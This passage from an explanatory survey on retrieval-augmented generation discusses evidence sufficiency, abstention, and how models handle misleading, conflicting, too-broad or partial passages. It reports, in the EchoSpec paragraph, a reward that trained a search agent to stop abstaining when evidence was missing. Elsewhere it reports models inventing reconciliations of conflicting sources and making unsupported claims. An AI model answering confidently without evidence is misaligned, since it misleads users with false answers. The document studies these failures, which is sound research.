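When the score is low, the system can search again, answer from memory, or abstain. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that searches again only if another search is likely to make the evidence sufficient. It also rewrites the query if the same search would probably return little new information. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) breaks the question into requirements and, much like S2G-RAG, searches for evidence to meet the next unmet requirement.

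A low score can mean that the passages contradict an answer or that they merely fail to support it, and *SURE-RAG* separates these two cases. If the passages contradict the answer, they may already contain the right one, so the system should reread them before it searches.

Searching again is risky when the collection doesn't contain the answer, because each new set of passages is another chance to mistake a passage that only comes close to answering the question for evidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and answers from sufficient passages are right 95% of the time. Such an answer is then worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05, or 0.75 points on average. If each search deducts 0.05 points and the judge never accepts insufficient passages, searching again is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 7%. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed searches and the reader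 then answers incorrectly, the chance of success must be above 26%.

The *Minecraft* tests suggest that this risk is real. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval when the models judged the passages insufficient. In 30 of 40 model configurations, the models became significantly less likely to report that they lacked an answer, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The original search had already found the target passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so more retrieval could add little. A team whose first search fails more often could see a larger benefit.

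Training can make a search agent less likely to give up when evidence is missing. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that before training, a 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence was missing, but after 100 training steps it abstained on only 3–14%. The reward gave credit only for matching the gold answer, and every training question had one, so abstaining never earned credit. Limiting the number of searches and setting a threshold outside the agent is safer than relying on the agent to give up.

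Answering from memory makes sense if the answer is likely enough to be right and users haven't been promised a source. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately estimate how likely the reader's answer from memory and its answer from the passages are to be right. Their system gives the more reliable answer and abstains if both estimates are below 0.5, which is the correct threshold when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 65.0% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The best prompting method answered 59.8% and got 28.8% of those wrong. This advantage may be smaller on new questions, because only the estimators had labeled training data from the same five datasets.

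The higher penalty of 4 would raise the threshold for both answers to 0.8. An answer from memory should also come with a statement that the documents don't support it, so the user doesn't mistake it for a sourced answer.

If no further search is worthwhile and the reader's memory is unreliable, the system should abstain and explain what is missing, without treating a gap in its documents as proof that something doesn't exist. When Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game had no such item, so the protection was zero. The item did exist, but Wikipedia-style pages about it appeared only after the collection's cutoff date. Gemma 4 31B answered better, replying that the context didn't contain the answer and listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

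## Passages that mislead or answer only in part

A correct yes-or-no judgment of sufficiency can still lead to a bad answer. By definition, d1 (Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*) and a passage that dates Bong's birth to 1959 are sufficient, but the answer they support is wrong. If the retriever also returns d2, which gives 1969, the passages conflict. If the only passage about Bong's birth gives "the 1960s", the answer is less precise than the question requires.

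### One false passage among five

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) built the GRAB-RAG benchmark to compare missing and misleading evidence on the same questions. He took 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and gave the reader five passages in one of four conditions.

| Condition | Passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Gold passages, repeated to fill five places | Answer |
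| Degraded | Gold passages in three places, near misses in two | Answer |
| Missing | Five near misses | Abstain |
| Misleading | One gold passage edited to give a wrong answer, four near misses | Abstain |

The edits replace a name with another of the same type, or shift a year or number. In one edited passage, Jaime Jarrín takes office as president of India instead of Ram Nath Kovind. A clean replacement was possible for only 532 of the 1,000 questions. In a sample of 200 edits, 13% still made no sense, including one that put Indonesia in conflict with Samuel Adams Brewery.

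Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) under five abstention policies. "Right answers lost" is the share of questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the second policy but declined to answer under the policy in that row.

| Policy | Misleading sets answered | Supportive sets answered | Right answers lost |
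|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context, with no mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the context lacks enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reason about sufficiency first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Second policy plus a check against memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Second policy plus an entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Having the models first reason about whether the evidence was sufficient helped little.

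The models answered about 63% of the misleading sets from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a false name is easier to notice in a multi-hop question because it often breaks the chain of facts. The lower rate may also arise because he included only one of each HotpotQA question's two gold passages in the misleading set, so many of these sets probably lack a needed fact. Abstaining on those sets would be correct even if the passage were true.

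### Checking the passages against memory

The memory check runs the reader once with the passages and once without. If the reader abstains with the passages, the system abstains too. If the reader gives no answer from memory, or gives one with confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise, the system answers only when the two answers nearly match.

This check lost half of the right answers because the models' memories were poor. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions in the misleading condition, but their average stated confidence when they answered was 91.4. When a good passage contradicted a model's memory, the memory was usually wrong.

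The entailment check uses a separate model to compare each passage with the sentence "The answer to [question] is [answer from memory]". The system abstains if any passage contradicts that sentence. To test how many right answers were lost because the remembered answer was wrong, Setiawan replaced it with the gold answer for Llama on Natural Questions. The share of right answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1% on supportive sets, but only from 63.9% to 58.3% on degraded ones. The entailment model probably treats some near misses as contradictions. If so, the check would be impractical even if the remembered answer were always right, because ordinary search results contain many near misses.

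Both checks fail when the model's memory and the passage contain the same error. If the model also remembers 1959 as Bong's birth year, the two answers match and no passage contradicts the remembered answer, so the system answers "1959". Setiawan uses this to explain why, under the entailment check, none of Llama's remaining answers to misleading sets from Natural Questions was right. But a randomly chosen false name will seldom match a model's memory, so many of the remaining errors may come from questions where the model had no confident memory. Phi, for example, declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions when given no passages. Shared errors are probably more common outside the benchmark, since a popular misconception can appear in both the training data and the retrieved pages.

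### Whether this is a failure to judge answerability

GRAB-RAG counts every answer to a misleading set as an error, even a right answer from memory. But a reader that answers "Jaime Jarrín" has correctly recognized that its passages contain an answer. Setiawan also notes that readers are prompted to judge whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. The 41.6% figure is therefore poor evidence that readers misjudge answerability. The exceptions are the sets whose edits made no sense and the HotpotQA sets that lack a needed passage, because abstaining on these is right by any definition.

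A system misled by a passage gives its user a false answer with a source attached, and its confidence may not reveal the problem. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that misleading passages made models more confident in wrong answers, even when only part of the retrieved text was misleading.

A system therefore needs to estimate a passage's reliability separately from its sufficiency, using outside information such as the passage's source or a second independent search. *BELIEFRAG* scores the two separately and tries to correct the evidence when reliability falls below 0.30. But its reliability score rises with relevance and support and falls with conflict, so a false passage could still score well if it is relevant and nothing contradicts it.

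### Passages that contradict each other

Contradictions are common in web results. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) had annotators read up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that also contains ambiguous ones. For about 25% of the questions, the results gave conflicting answers. The rate is approximate because one annotator labeled each question, and agreement with an expert on 50 examples was 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ConflictRAG* (2026) detected conflicts for about 68% of the AmbigQA queries it used, so the rate depends heavily on the questions.

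In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted the search results for 458 queries by how the sources differed and specified a suitable response for each type of difference.

| Type | Queries | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" for the *Titanic*'s departure | Answer directly |
| Complementary answers | 115 | Whether public transportation is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers |
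| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage | Prefer the latest source |
| Misinformation | 5 | A wrong premiere date for a television season | Ignore the false source |

Cattan and colleagues chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't describe searches in general. Yet they found only five cases of misinformation, which suggests that errors like those in GRAB-RAG are rare near the top of Google's results. Such errors could be more common in a collection that an attacker can edit.

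A system can't choose among these responses based on a single "insufficient" label. *SURE-RAG*, for example, puts unresolved conflicts in the same class as missing facts. Another search may find a missing fact but won't settle a dispute among researchers.

The best evidence for a separate "conflict" outcome is that models respond better when given the type of conflict or asked to predict it first. Giving them the correct type raised the share of suitable responses by an average of 24 percentage points. Having them predict it raised the share by nine, although the best model predicted the type correctly only 65.3% of the time. Predicting the type raised Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning from 36.2% to 73.3% suitable responses on conflicting opinions, but lowered it from 78.4% to 74.7% when there was no conflict. It didn't help models find the right answer on questions that had one, so it mainly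 improves how they present disagreement.

Models often fail to report that their sources disagree. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, tested eight models on climate and health questions with conflicting sources. Without being told to look for conflicts, the models reported only 38–68% of the conflicting pairs of answers. Telling them to do so raised this share by 8 to 28 points, but slightly lowered the quality of their answers when the sources agreed. In a manual check of 80 faulty responses, 42% gave one answer and left out the others, 17% merged the answers into a vaguer one, and 13% gave an invented explanation that reconciled them.

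Conflicts that researchers construct may be easier to detect than natural ones. Huq and colleagues' three-way probe detected 84–94% of the conflicting sets with three of its models, but each set contained two nearly identical documents. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on the classes for conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence.

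In *EvidentialRAG*, Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) build the extra outcome into a system that answers directly, answers while taking the conflict into account, or abstains. They report better behavior when evidence conflicts and results close to those of the best comparable method on ordinary questions.

### Passages that answer too broadly

A passage can also be true and relevant but too general. When asked "What disease does lovastatin treat?", a system may retrieve a passage saying that the drug treats hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), while the recorded answer is familial hyperlipidemia, a specific inherited form. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies how models respond to such passages. The name stands for "category-level answering from deficient evidence", which means giving a specific answer when the passage names only a broader category.

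One study used facts about drugs and diseases from a medical database, along with MONDO, a catalog that arranges diseases into families. Each page of text about a drug either named the disease, named only its family, or mentioned neither (a "silent" page). Models chose among five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". In the main comparison, the four wrong diseases were all close relatives of the right one, so knowing the family did little to help models choose.

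| Model | Abstained, silent page | Abstained, family only | Answers correct, disease named | Answers correct, family only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 95.0% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 83.7% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 90.6% | 53.3% |

The columns compare different questions, some of which may be harder than others. Rayeed and colleagues therefore asked every question without a page too, and measured how much the page changed the abstention rate. Averaged over the three models, silent pages raised it by 28.5 points and family-only pages by 14.7. The difference is

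Δ = 14.7 − 28.5 = −13.8 points.

Qwen contributed almost nothing to this effect. It already abstained less often on the family-only questions before it saw a page.

In a second experiment, Rayeed and colleagues tested the same 130 questions with two edited versions of each page, which had originally named the disease. One version replaced the disease's name with that of its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when given the family name, with right answers 12.3 points higher and wrong answers 5.1 points higher. In many of these questions, the family name could rule out wrong options from other families.

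The same pattern appeared with species, where a page might name only the genus of a butterfly's food plant. On pages that named only the family, 22–28% of the models' answers were right, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

In the test, OLMo 2 correctly named the disease that lovastatin treats when given no page, but switched to a related disease after reading a page that mentioned only "hyperlipidemia". Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, abstained without a page and answered correctly after reading one.

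Simple remedies did not work well:

- **Confidence:** its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.59–0.72 on family-only pages, compared with 0.73–0.87 when the page named the disease.
- **A larger model:** Qwen2.5 14B was no more accurate than the 7B version on family-only pages.
- **An instruction to abstain if the page names only a broad category:** this raised abstention on family-only pages by 15.2 points, but it had almost as large an effect on silent pages (14.0 points) and also made the models abstain more often when the page named the disease (9.1 points).

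The multiple-choice format probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because it doesn't offer "hyperlipidemia" as an answer. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that identified only the disease family, and 17.5–45.0% of the answers named the family. Such an answer is true and may be all the user needs, so whether the passage is sufficient depends on how specific the answer has to be.

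If the user needs the exact disease, the family name can narrow the search. Given the right family, the catalog produced a list with a median of 14 diseases that included the recorded answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right family is difficult because an article about a drug also names side effects and other conditions. When Qwen2.5 7B chose the family, the list included the recorded answer only 30.0% of the time. The whole process recovered a correct disease for 26.8% of the facts.

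### Questions that the passages answer in part

Some questions have several parts, and the passages may answer only some of them. A yes-or-no judge would have to reject the whole set of passages, even though they answer part of the question.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested models on 30 cases with three-part questions and scored each part separately. One question asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score it requires and whether a 70% average is enough. Without an instruction to use only the supplied text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the text and point out any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, but Llama then withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

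The remaining errors were mostly answers that overstated the text. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5. Such errors are hard to count. With Haiku as the judge, 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's had an unsupported addition, but with a stronger judge, the figures were 17% and 19%.

### Outcomes beyond sufficient and insufficient

These results support four further outcomes, though the evidence for them is uneven.

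| Outcome | *Parasite* example | What the system should do | Evidence for a separate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One passage says 1969, another 1959 | Compare dates and sources, and report any disagreement that remains | Good: conflicts are common, and models respond better when they know the type |
| Too broad | "Born in the 1960s" | Give the broad answer as such, or look up the specific one | Good that it reduces abstention, weak that a lookup fixes it |
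| Partly covered | The passages give the birth year, but the question also asks for the birthplace | Answer the covered part and search for the rest | Limited to one small study |
| Unreliable | The only birth year given is 1959, from a doubtful source | Look for independent confirmation | Clear for planted errors and small models, but no dependable check yet |

Several of these problems can occur at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tested sets that combined ambiguous questions, misinformation and irrelevant passages, and its own method scored only 34.4%. Separate scores for coverage, agreement, specificity and reliability are therefore safer than a single label. Checking coverage first makes sense because a search for the missing part may also find passages that confirm or contradict those already retrieved.
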